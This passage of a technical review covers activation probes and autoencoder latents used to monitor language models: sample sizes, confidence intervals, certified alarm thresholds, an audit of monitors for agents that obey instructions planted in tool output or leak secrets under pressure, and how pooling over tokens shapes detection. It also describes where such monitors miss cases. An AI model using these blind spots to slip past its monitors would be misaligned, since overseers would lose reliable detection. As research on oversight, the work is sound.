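A probe that uses the difference of averages shows how much the discarded negatives are worth. Its direction contains sampling error from both averages. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the variance of this error in each dimension is

v × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where v is the variance of the activations, about 0.049 in the running example. With n examples of each class, the variance is 2v/n. With n positives and unlimited negatives it is v/n, the same as with 2n examples of each. For this kind of probe, extra negatives can therefore never be worth more than doubling the size of the balanced dataset.

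That can still be a lot when positives are very scarce. The errors in 1,024 dimensions add up, so with one positive example and unlimited negatives, the sampling error is about seven times as long as the true direction. In the running example, the approximate results are:

| Positives | AUROC, equal number of negatives | AUROC, 1,750 negatives | Sensitivity at 1% FPR, equal number of negatives | Sensitivity at 1% FPR, 1,750 negatives |
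|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 17% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 81% | 91% |

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the idea on real models. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to detect spam in the Enron-Spam emails, and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark. They compared balanced training with training on all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. They also tested the email probes on spam text messages (SMS). The table shows the average change when all the negatives were used instead of a balanced set, for the five probe types with the highest AUROC.

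| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall at 1% FPR, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall at 1% FPR, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The simple calculation roughly predicts the AUROC gains on the first two datasets, including that they nearly disappear once there are plenty of positives. The shift in log-odds can't be the cause, because neither measure depends on the constant. Regularisation may have contributed, however. The linear probes used class weights that give both classes the same total influence, and this total grows with the number of examples. The penalty on large weights stayed the same, so it would have constrained the probe less in the larger training sets.

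On SMS messages, however, recall at the strict threshold fell in both ranges, and by more when positives were plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive. Recall may have fallen because all the extra negatives were emails, so the probe learned details of legitimate email that do not carry over to text messages. If so, a developer would do better to add negatives from varied sources than more of the same kind.

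Their test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the results don't directly measure precision for a rare feature. They also removed examples that the underlying model got wrong, such as spam that Gemma did not label as spam when asked. That is reasonable for studying whether a probe can extract information the model contains. But a spam filter in use would also receive messages like the ones removed, and would probably miss more of those than of the ones kept.

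Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to compensate for scarce positives by having another language model, GPT-4o mini, write new spam based on one to ten real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 percentage points on average for the five best types of probe, about as much as doubling the real examples. Across all 13 types, tripling worked best. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made results worse, particularly with very few real examples, though probes on autoencoder latents kept improving.

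Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to overfit to the style of the generated text. Some of the generated emails they read were very similar to each other, even though their software rejected exact duplicates. Near-copies repeat the quirks of the original examples, so they do little to reduce the sampling error in the average. Tyagi and Heimersheim also doubt that the method would carry over easily to misaligned behaviour. Spam is a simple concept for current models, but a model asked to imitate a subtle kind of misalignment might produce little variety, and its examples would be hard to check.

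The size of the monitored model also seems to matter. Among Qwen3 models, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples to reach the same performance, especially when there were ten or fewer. On text messages, however, probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than those on the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Sparse autoencoder latents as detectors

A sparse autoencoder learns its latents without labels, so using them is attractive when there are few positive examples. If one latent detects the feature, a developer needs only enough examples to identify that latent. A probe can also use several latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic probe on those latents alone.

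Researchers expected latent-based probes to do well when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and tested them on 113 classification tasks. For each task with scarce or unbalanced data, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus latent-based probes. The comparison shows what a developer gains from having latent-based probes available. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would choose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on test data would be slightly worse than with the ordinary methods alone.

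Kantamneni and colleagues tested class imbalance by varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%, using the same share in training and testing. Adding latent-based probes to the list brought no average gain at any ratio, although the selection procedure tended to choose them more often at the extremes. The same was true in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The rarest setting, 5%, is still 50 times the prevalence in the running example, so the study doesn't show what happens with much rarer features.

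Tillman and Mossing got better results with latent-based probes in a version of GPT-4o. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and they detected harassment, violence and false answers better than ordinary probes on the last token. But in two of four tests on a different kind of text from the training data, they did worse than ordinary probes that had performed equally well on text like the training data. The ordinary probes were also at a disadvantage because they used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave latent-based probes access to all tokens, the probes beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. This share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a suitable way to combine tokens.

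Latents can also fail in ways that the usual test data does not reveal. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of at least 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on text translated into French. When they tested the phrase by itself in 15 other languages, the latent was less active in all of them than in English, and it did not fire on the French version at all. A developer who used it to detect the concept would therefore miss the French phrase at any threshold.

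### Interpretable latents that miss cases

Researchers usually work out what a latent detects by looking at text that activates it. If all the examples mention watermelons, they call it a watermelon latent. These examples are evidence about the latent's precision, but they cannot show how many mentions of watermelons it misses.

Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) developed a way to measure a latent's sensitivity without describing the feature in words. They collected 15 texts that activate the latent and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They applied this method to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B.

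Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Poor imitations by the language model could explain these failures, so Tian and colleagues showed people 62 generated texts that had failed to activate highly interpretable latents, mixed with real activating texts and unrelated ones. The reviewers rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, nearly the same as the 83% for genuine activating texts. They judged only one of the failed texts to be unrelated.

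This sensitivity differs from the one defined at the start because the activating examples themselves define the feature. If a latent responds to "living room" only in English, all its examples will be in English, and so will the new texts. The latent would get a high score even though it fails on French. The results may therefore understate how often a latent misses the broader concept it is named after.

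Tian and colleagues also excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, or about one in 130,000, and latents that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. The two filters removed up to 79% of latents in the million-latent autoencoders. The study therefore covers features as common as the one in the running example but leaves out much rarer ones and those that need a long context.

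Part of the problem may come from feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stops firing on inputs that a more specific latent already covers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Text about India is also about Asia, so a latent for each should fire on it. Instead, the autoencoder may learn one latent for India and another for everything Asian except India.

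Autoencoder training encourages this because it rewards reconstructing the activation accurately while keeping the total activity of the latents low. Suppose "Asia" and "India" have perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. With a separate latent for each, a text about India needs a total activity of 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions can produce the same reconstruction with an activity of √2, or about 1.4. The autoencoder therefore does better if the India latent also represents "Asia" and the Asia latent stays inactive for that text.

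*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrated this with four artificial features, including a specific feature that occurred only when a more general one did. The latent for the general feature learned to fire when that feature occurred without the specific one, and the latent for the specific feature learned to represent both. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this arrangement, so absorption is not just a sign of unfinished training.

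The resulting misses are concentrated on particular words. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a latent for words beginning with S that might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Its overall sensitivity would be 95%, but its sensitivity to some words may be zero. If the latent is completely inactive on those words, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag every text where the latent is correctly inactive. *SAEBench* often found partial absorption, where the general latent still fires weakly. A lower threshold could then recover some of the missed cases.

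A linear probe often detects what an absorbed latent misses, and *SAEBench* uses this to detect absorption. It trains a logistic probe for each first letter and identifies the main latents for that letter. It then looks for words on which those latents account for too little of the probe's score, while other latents that point in a similar direction make up the difference. The information is still in the activation, but the autoencoder has assigned it to a different latent.

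Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. It also fell with size in all seven designs they compared, including one intended to reduce such problems. Absorption would produce this pattern, because more latents leave room for more specific features that can activate in place of general ones, but Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of the decline it explains.

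Adding the specific latents to the general one can prevent most of these misses. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on more latents generally performed better, which would be expected if a single latent often covers only part of a feature. But finding the specific latents requires positive examples of the cases that the general latent misses, and a developer who has those examples can also use them to train an ordinary linear probe.

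## Estimating sensitivity and specificity from few or imperfect labels

The running example's sensitivity of 98.8% comes from a formula, but the developer of a real probe has to estimate its error rates from labelled examples. Sensitivity can be estimated only from positive examples and specificity only from negative ones, so when a feature is rare, specificity is easy to estimate and sensitivity is hard.

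### How few positives limit the estimate

If a probe detects 9 of 10 positive examples, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but a probe with a true sensitivity of 65% would do at least this well about one time in twelve. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

The simplest formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share detected and n is the number of positives. It works badly for small samples. For 9 out of 10 it gives a range of 71% to 109%, and for 10 out of 10 it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every sensitivity p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard deviations of p:

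|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Positives detected | Estimated sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The formula does not include the number of negatives, so adding more of them would not change these intervals. A probe that needs only a few positives for training, like some of Tyagi and Heimersheim's, still needs many more for testing.

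Published results often rest on a few dozen positives. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studies language-model agents that another agent repeatedly presses to reveal a secret. A linear probe reads the target agent's activations just before each response and predicts whether that response will contain the secret. In test runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe detected 31 of 38 leaks, or 82%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 91%. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read the model's private reasoning detected 14 of 26, with an interval of 35% to 71%.

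Some differences are clear even in small samples. A language model that read the conversation, with no training on the task, caught only 10 of the same 38 leaks while flagging about as many harmless responses. The interval for its sensitivity is 15% to 42%, well below the probe's. But Raghav could not distinguish the probe's performance from that of a simple text classifier trained on the same labelled responses. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 and the probe's was 0.98.

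### Finding enough positives

At a prevalence of 0.001, a developer who labels randomly chosen inputs needs about 100,000 labels to find 100 positives. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no positives. The sample size needed to find a fixed number of positives is inversely proportional to the prevalence. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) uses only 20 positives at its lowest prevalence, one in a million, which still requires about 20 million simulated cases.

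The same 100,000 labels are more than enough to estimate the false positive rate. In the running example, they would estimate the 1.2% rate to within about 0.07 percentage points, while 100 positives would leave sensitivity uncertain by several percentage points.

Developers can find positives faster by searching for keywords or writing examples themselves, but the estimate then applies to the kind of positive they looked for. A keyword search for harmful requests, for example, tends to find blatant ones, which a probe may detect more easily than the rest. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) shows the general problem on a benchmark of sound recordings, where accuracy on the labelled subset depended strongly on how the researchers chose it. Random selection gave nearly the right answer on average over 500 runs, but single runs varied so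 much that the paper calls the method highly unreliable in practice.

### Tokens from the same text

The intervals above assume independent examples, and tokens from the same text are not independent. If a probe misses French in one token of an unusual passage, it will probably miss it in the next one too. A standard formula from survey sampling converts n related examples into an equivalent number of independent ones:

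effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of examples from each text, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two examples from the same text. ρ is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the probe always detects either all of a text's positive tokens or none.

Suppose a test set has 100 positive tokens, 20 from each of five texts, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 100/10.5, or about 9.5. Detecting 90 of the 100 tokens then provides no more information than detecting 9 of 10 independent ones, so the interval widens from 83–94% to about 60–98%. Taking more tokens from the same five texts would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 with this correlation.

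Errors on negatives cluster in the same way. Raghav set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless responses. The median run had 23 responses, so if errors were independent, about 69% of the runs in which the agent never leaked would have had at least one false alarm. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms tended to occur together in the same runs.

One remedy is to use a single example from each text. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a set of whole texts at random with replacement, recalculates the sensitivity on each set, and gives the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. This keeps related examples together, but it needs more than a handful of texts to be reliable.

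### Labelling inputs the probe did not flag

Labelling only the inputs on which a probe fired gives its precision but does not show which positives it missed. The same is true of labelling only the texts that activate an autoencoder latent.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an economics example where a language model labels job postings as remote or not. Checking the flagged postings reveals nothing alarming, and removing the wrongly flagged ones barely changes the estimated relation between remote work and pay. The error in that estimate comes mainly from remote postings that the model missed, because they are counted in the comparison group.

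The remedy is to label a random sample of unflagged inputs as well. Suppose a probe reads 1,000,000 inputs and flags 2,000. The developer labels all 2,000 and finds that 900 are correct. A random sample of 10,000 from the other 998,000 contains one positive. The estimated number of missed occurrences is then 998,000/10,000, or about 100, and the estimated sensitivity is

900 / (900 + 100) = 90%

This estimate depends heavily on the one positive in the sample. A single positive in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000. The probe may therefore have missed between 3 and 556 occurrences, which gives an interval for sensitivity of roughly 62% to 99.7%.

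If the probe missed 100 occurrences, a sample of this size would still contain no positives more than a third of the time, and the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. When a sample contains no positives, the "rule of three" bounds the number of missed occurrences. If an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that allows up to 300 missed occurrences, so the sensitivity could be as low as 75%.

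Smaller samples make the problem worse. With only 1,000 unflagged inputs, the estimate would be 100% about nine times in ten, and at most 47% the rest of the time. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in legal searches, which have to find nearly all the relevant documents in a huge collection. He warns that people who evaluate their own system have a perverse incentive to label fewer documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to reveal a miss.

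The estimate is also too high on average when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its recall is 25%. Labeling 100 of the returned documents and 100 of the rest gives an average estimate of 31%.

Some common intervals are also unreliable here. In simulations modelled on legal searches, 95% intervals based on a normal approximation contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. Webber recommends a Bayesian method whose intervals contained it 95% of the time. The method estimates the proportion of positives separately in the flagged and unflagged groups, starting each with a weak prior equivalent to half a positive and half a negative label. It then uses simulation to combine the two estimates into an interval for recall. In the example above, this interval is about 66% to 99%, close to the first one.

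When the flagged group is also too large to label in full, the developer has to divide the labels between the two groups. Webber found that using 20% of the labels on flagged items and 80% on unflagged ones gave nearly the narrowest interval for recall across a range of conditions. However, this split makes the estimate of precision less accurate.

Sampling unflagged inputs separately from different score ranges can make the estimate steadier. In the running example, the threshold is 0.84 and 1,000 of a million tokens have the feature. The probe misses about 231 of these, and 219 of the misses are among the roughly 12,000 tokens that score between 0.5 and 0.84. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged tokens would include about two misses. If 5,000 of the 10,000 labeled tokens came from that score range instead, they would include about 92.

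A guarantee still requires many labels, however. If the other 5,000 labels reveal no misses among the 987,000 lowest-scoring tokens, the rule of three still allows up to about 590 misses there. The developer can ignore this possibility only by assuming that missed occurrences score just below the threshold. That assumption would be unsafe for an absorbed autoencoder latent, which can be completely inactive on some of the inputs it is supposed to detect. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) is part of a line of work that combines this division into groups with importance sampling, which makes some inputs more likely than others to be labeled and reweights the results to compensate.

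### When some labels are wrong

Even a very low rate of labelling errors can ruin an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the labeller correctly marks every positive in a million tokens but also marks 0.5% of the negatives as positive. At a prevalence of 0.001, there are 1,000 true positives and 4,995 false ones, so five out of six labelled positives do not have the feature. The running example's probe fires on 988 of the true positives and, correctly, on only 59 of the false ones. Its apparent sensitivity is

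(988 + 59) / (1,000 + 4,995) ≈ 17%

although it actually detects 98.8%. The error in the other direction does little harm. If the labeller missed a fifth of the real positives at random, the estimated sensitivity would stay the same, and the apparent false positive rate would rise only from 1.18% to 1.20%.

If the labeller's own error rates are known, a standard formula corrects the estimate. Write u for the share of true negatives that the labeller marks as positive. The corrected sensitivity is then

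(flagged and labelled positive − u × flagged) / (labelled positive − u × all inputs)

The subtractions remove the labels expected to be wrong. They remove slightly too much from the numerator and denominator, but in the same proportion, so the ratio is still correct. In the example, the probe flags 12,806 tokens in total, and the formula gives (1,047 − 64)/(5,995 − 5,000), or 98.8%. Specificity has a corresponding correction that uses the labeller's miss rate. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives similar formulas for medical tests, starting from the true number of patients with the disease.

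*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this correction, which other medical statisticians had developed. In one real dataset, doctors had compared a cell test for precancerous lesions with biopsies, which are also imperfect. Biopsy found lesions in 62 of 261 patients, and the cell test was positive for 40 of those 62, or 65%. Given a false positive rate of 9% for biopsy, the correction raises the cell test's estimated sensitivity to 89%.

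The correction is much less reliable for rare features because its denominator is a small difference between two large numbers. If the developer in the token example took u to be 0.45% instead of 0.5%, the formula would give a sensitivity of 66%, and at 0.55% it would give an impossible 197%. Measuring u to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 carefully checked negatives. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that impossible values can occur when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. In one set of simulations at a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was about 5 trillion.

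The correction also assumes that, for inputs with the same true status, the probe's errors are unrelated to the labeller's. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the correction fails when this assumption is substantially wrong. Related errors are likely if a language model labelled the data and a developer trained the probe on labels from the same model, since the probe may have learned the labeller's mistakes. In the extreme case where the probe fires on every input the labeller wrongly marked positive, its apparent sensitivity is 99.8% and its "corrected" sensitivity is nearly 600%.

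A better approach is to check the labelled positives a second time. There are about 6,000 of them in the token example, so a careful review would take less than 1% of the effort of relabelling everything, and it would remove most of the errors that matter. Researchers can sometimes avoid human or model judgement. Raghav's secrets were random strings, so software could find every leak by exact matching. This made the test narrower, because it excluded leaks in which the agent rewords or encodes the secret.

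### Certifying a threshold from negatives

If the threshold is set so that exactly 5% of the available negatives exceed it, the actual false positive rate can still be above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation did no better. The sample is as likely to contain too few high-scoring negatives as too many, and when it contains too few, the threshold ends up too low.

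Their solution is to set the threshold higher, by an amount that depends on the sample size. The developer sets aside n negatives that played no part in training, sorts them by score, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n negatives score below the point that a share α of all negatives exceed. Each one does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the chance of failure is at most

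Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer picks the smallest k for which this chance is 5% or less. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

The strictest choice is the highest score in the sample, k = n. It fails only if all n negatives score below the critical point, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

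n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable FPR | Independent negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer negatives than the minimum, no finite threshold has the guarantee, and only a probe that never fires is certain to stay within the limit. A threshold set from the minimum number is usually stricter than necessary. With 299 negatives and a limit of 1%, the actual false positive rate averages about 0.33%. In the running example, this would reduce sensitivity from 98.6% to roughly 94% on average. Larger samples allow thresholds with false positive rates closer to the limit.

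The guarantee holds only if the negatives are independent, come from the same distribution as the negatives in use, and were not used to train the probe. When Raghav set a threshold on the probe's training data, it raised false alarms in 29% of harmless runs instead of the intended 5% or so.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Xueping Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (October 2026) applied certified thresholds to monitors in four settings. In the first, monitors had to recognise high-stakes inputs, using McKenzie and colleagues' data. In the second, they had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, before the model wrote anything. In the third, which used the AgentDojo benchmark, they had to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. In the fourth, they had to predict whether an agent would fail at a task in SuiteCRM,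 a customer-records program that it operated through a web browser.

For each setting, Gao compared monitors based on text or other visible information, on activations, and on both. Gao chose thresholds to keep false positives within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. Before looking at results at these thresholds, Gao defined success as detecting at least 80% of positives at both limits, but no monitor did so.

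| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Negatives used for thresholds | FPR and sensitivity at the 5% limit | FPR and sensitivity at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text and activations | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | Visible information and activations | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | Last-token activation | 0.803 | 100 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
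| AgentDojo | Average activation | 0.922 | 100 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| SuiteCRM | Last-token activation | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The average-activation monitor for AgentDojo has a high AUROC (0.922), yet at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 positive cases. Even allowing for the small sample, its true sensitivity at that threshold is unlikely to exceed about 9%. The two results differ partly because the AUROC compares single attempts by the agent, while the detection rates group ten attempts at the same task into one case, which lets false alarms accumulate.

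Gao separates three causes of failure. One is too little data to set a threshold. SuiteCRM had only 23 independent negatives, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the certified policy was never to fire. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success. Scarce data probably also contributed to the misses on high-stakes inputs. With 69 negatives, only the highest score qualifies as a threshold at the 5% limit, which gives an expected false positive rate of about 1.4%. The observed rate was 0.7%, so a larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and caught more positives.

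Another cause is overlap between the scores of positives and negatives, which a larger sample for setting the threshold cannot fix. This is clearest in the refusal setting, because it had 372 negatives. For the monitor that used only activations, replacing the certified threshold at the 5% limit with an uncertified one raised sensitivity only from 72% to 75%. Using more of the available data to set the threshold did not solve the problem either.

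The third cause is a change in the data between setting the threshold and using it. On AgentDojo, three monitors with a 10% limit on false alarms had actual rates of 18.7% to 20%. The lowest rate came from 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been 0.17%. More data from the old distribution would have made the threshold more precise for that distribution, but would not have corrected for the change.

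An overall rate can also hide differences within a test set. At the 5% limit, the text-based AgentDojo monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. Both of its false alarms and all of its correct detections at that limit were on Slack tasks, so the results give almost no evidence that it provides protection on other tasks.

In the refusal setting, Gao also trained a probe to rank well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse probe for this use. The result is only suggestive, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced sensitivity from 72% to 57%.

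The audit found that activations can still improve monitoring. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64%. In the refusal setting, it raised detection from 61% to 72%. Gao reports both gains as real improvements over these comparison monitors, which might have done better with more training data or computing power.

The evidence is also uneven. Gao analysed the first two settings after seeing earlier results from the same benchmarks. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, although sensitivity on the other 762 was similar, at 71% and 77%. The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum set in advance, and the SuiteCRM test had one negative case fewer than its minimum. Both studies used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. None of the tests included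 an attacker who adapts to the monitor, and none measured the cost of reviewing alarms. The four settings are not a random sample of monitoring tasks, so they show some ways a probe with a high AUROC can fail but not how often this happens.

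## What changes when a probe reads a whole text

A probe scores every token, but most decisions are about something larger, such as whether to block a response, how to moderate a conversation, or whether an agent misbehaved during a task. Error rates for these larger units can be very different from the rates for single tokens, even with the same probe and threshold.

### How false alarms accumulate

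Suppose a system flags a text whenever the probe fires on at least one of its n tokens. If the text lacks the feature, each token has some probability p of a false detection. The probe stays silent on one token with probability 1 − p. If the tokens are independent, it stays silent on all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the FPR per text is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the running example, interference gives a p of 1.2% at a threshold of 0.5:

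| Tokens in the text | FPR per text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 200 | 91% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

Sensitivity per text is also misleadingly high. If the feature appears on one token of a 200-token text, the system flags the text about 99.9% of the time. But it would also flag 91% of 200-token texts without the feature, so a flag is almost no evidence that the feature is there.

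Real tokens are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives bounds that hold however the false detections are related:

p ≤ FPR per text ≤ min(1, np)

The false-positive rate for a text of n tokens is at least the per-token rate p, because one false detection is enough to flag the text. It is at most np, because the chance of at least one false detection cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each token. The rate equals p if false detections always occur on all of a text's tokens or none, and np if they never occur on more than one. For 200 tokens at 1.2% each, the bounds are 1.2% and 100%, so a developer who knows the token rate precisely still has to measure the text rate on whole texts.

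Prevalence also depends on whether we count tokens or texts. If one token in a thousand has the feature and these tokens are scattered at random, about 18% of 200-token texts contain it. If the feature instead fills whole texts, as French usually does, only 0.1% of texts contain it. A detector with a sensitivity of 75% and an FPR of 1% per text would have a precision of 94% when the tokens are scattered and 7% when the feature fills whole texts, even though the share of tokens with the feature is the same.

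### Averaging and taking the maximum

Flagging a text when any token's score exceeds the threshold is the same as comparing the text's highest score with the threshold. An alternative is to compare the average score. A compromise is to split the text into blocks, average the scores in each block, and compare the highest of those averages with the threshold.

The table compares these three methods in the running example, for texts of 200 independent tokens and blocks of ten. Each threshold is set so that 1% of texts without the feature exceed it.

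| How the feature appears | Maximum | Highest block average | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 on one token | 74% | 4% | 2% |
| Strength 0.5 on all ten tokens of one block | 42% | over 99.9% | 23% |
| Strength 0.2 on every token | 25% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |

To keep the FPR at 1% per text when using the maximum, only about one token in 20,000 can produce a false detection, so the threshold is 0.86. A token with the feature at full strength scores around 1 and usually exceeds this threshold. The average has a much lower threshold, 0.036, because the interference on 200 tokens mostly cancels. But one token at full strength raises the average by only 1/200, or 0.005, which is a third of a standard deviation.

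When every token carries a weak signal, the average score rises to 0.2, more than ten standard deviations above its threshold. Individual tokens still score far below the maximum's threshold of 0.86, so the maximum detects the text only if interference pushes one of them over it.

The better method should therefore depend on whether the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens or spread through the text, and published comparisons do disagree. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* compared six methods and found that plain and weighted averages did best. The paper suggests this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum came close on one set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been enough. Using only the last token's score did consistently badly.

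Detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) gave the opposite result. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum beat the average for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points of AUROC. A false answer may be wrong in only one name or date, and averaging would dilute the signal from that error. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the best method differed even between closely related tasks. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

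The last two papers combine activation vectors rather than scores. Averaging the activations and then applying a linear probe gives the same result as averaging the scores, because both steps are weighted sums. But taking the largest value of each entry across the text and then applying the probe can give a different result from taking the largest score. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probe's weights are (1, 1). Each token scores 1, but the combined vector (1, 1) scores 2. The probe could then fire on a combination of values that no single token had.

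### Windows, moving averages and learned weights

With the block method in the table, detection would fall from over 99.9% to about 85% if a block boundary cut the ten-token passage in half. Practical versions avoid this by sliding the window along one token at a time. This produces more averages that could exceed the threshold by chance, so the threshold has to be slightly higher.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect dangerous content as Anthropic's Claude models write, averaging its scores over a window of 16 tokens. They note that without averaging, one token with an extremely high score could get a whole harmless response flagged. They expect real harm to produce high scores on many tokens in a row, which would be a bad assumption for a feature that appears on single tokens.

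In use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores:

average = α × new score + (1 − α) × previous average

A moving average smooths more when α is smaller. In the running example, it divides the variance of the interference by (2 − α)/α, the same reduction as averaging that many tokens. At α = 0.5, which Kramár and colleagues chose for a similar probe, the factor is only 3. A single token at full strength then raises the moving average to about 0.5, and the probe would still detect roughly half of such tokens at an FPR of 1% per text. A moving average with a large α therefore behaves much more like the maximum than like the average.

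Another option is to let the probe learn which tokens matter. An attention-weighted probe computes two numbers for each token, a score v and a relevance s, and returns

Σ eˢ v / Σ eˢ

With exponential weights, a text's score is the plain average of its token scores if all tokens are equally relevant, and close to one token's score if that token is far more relevant than the rest. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), probes that classified short stories with exponential weights often relied too heavily on a single token. Plain averaging also did poorly, and weights proportional to relevance did best by far.

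Length is a problem for these weights too. Suppose one token in a text is harmful and gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a text of 200 tokens it receives 83% of the total weight, but in a text of 900,000 it receives 0.1%. The probe would have to learn much more extreme weights to handle the longer text, and short training texts don't require such weights.

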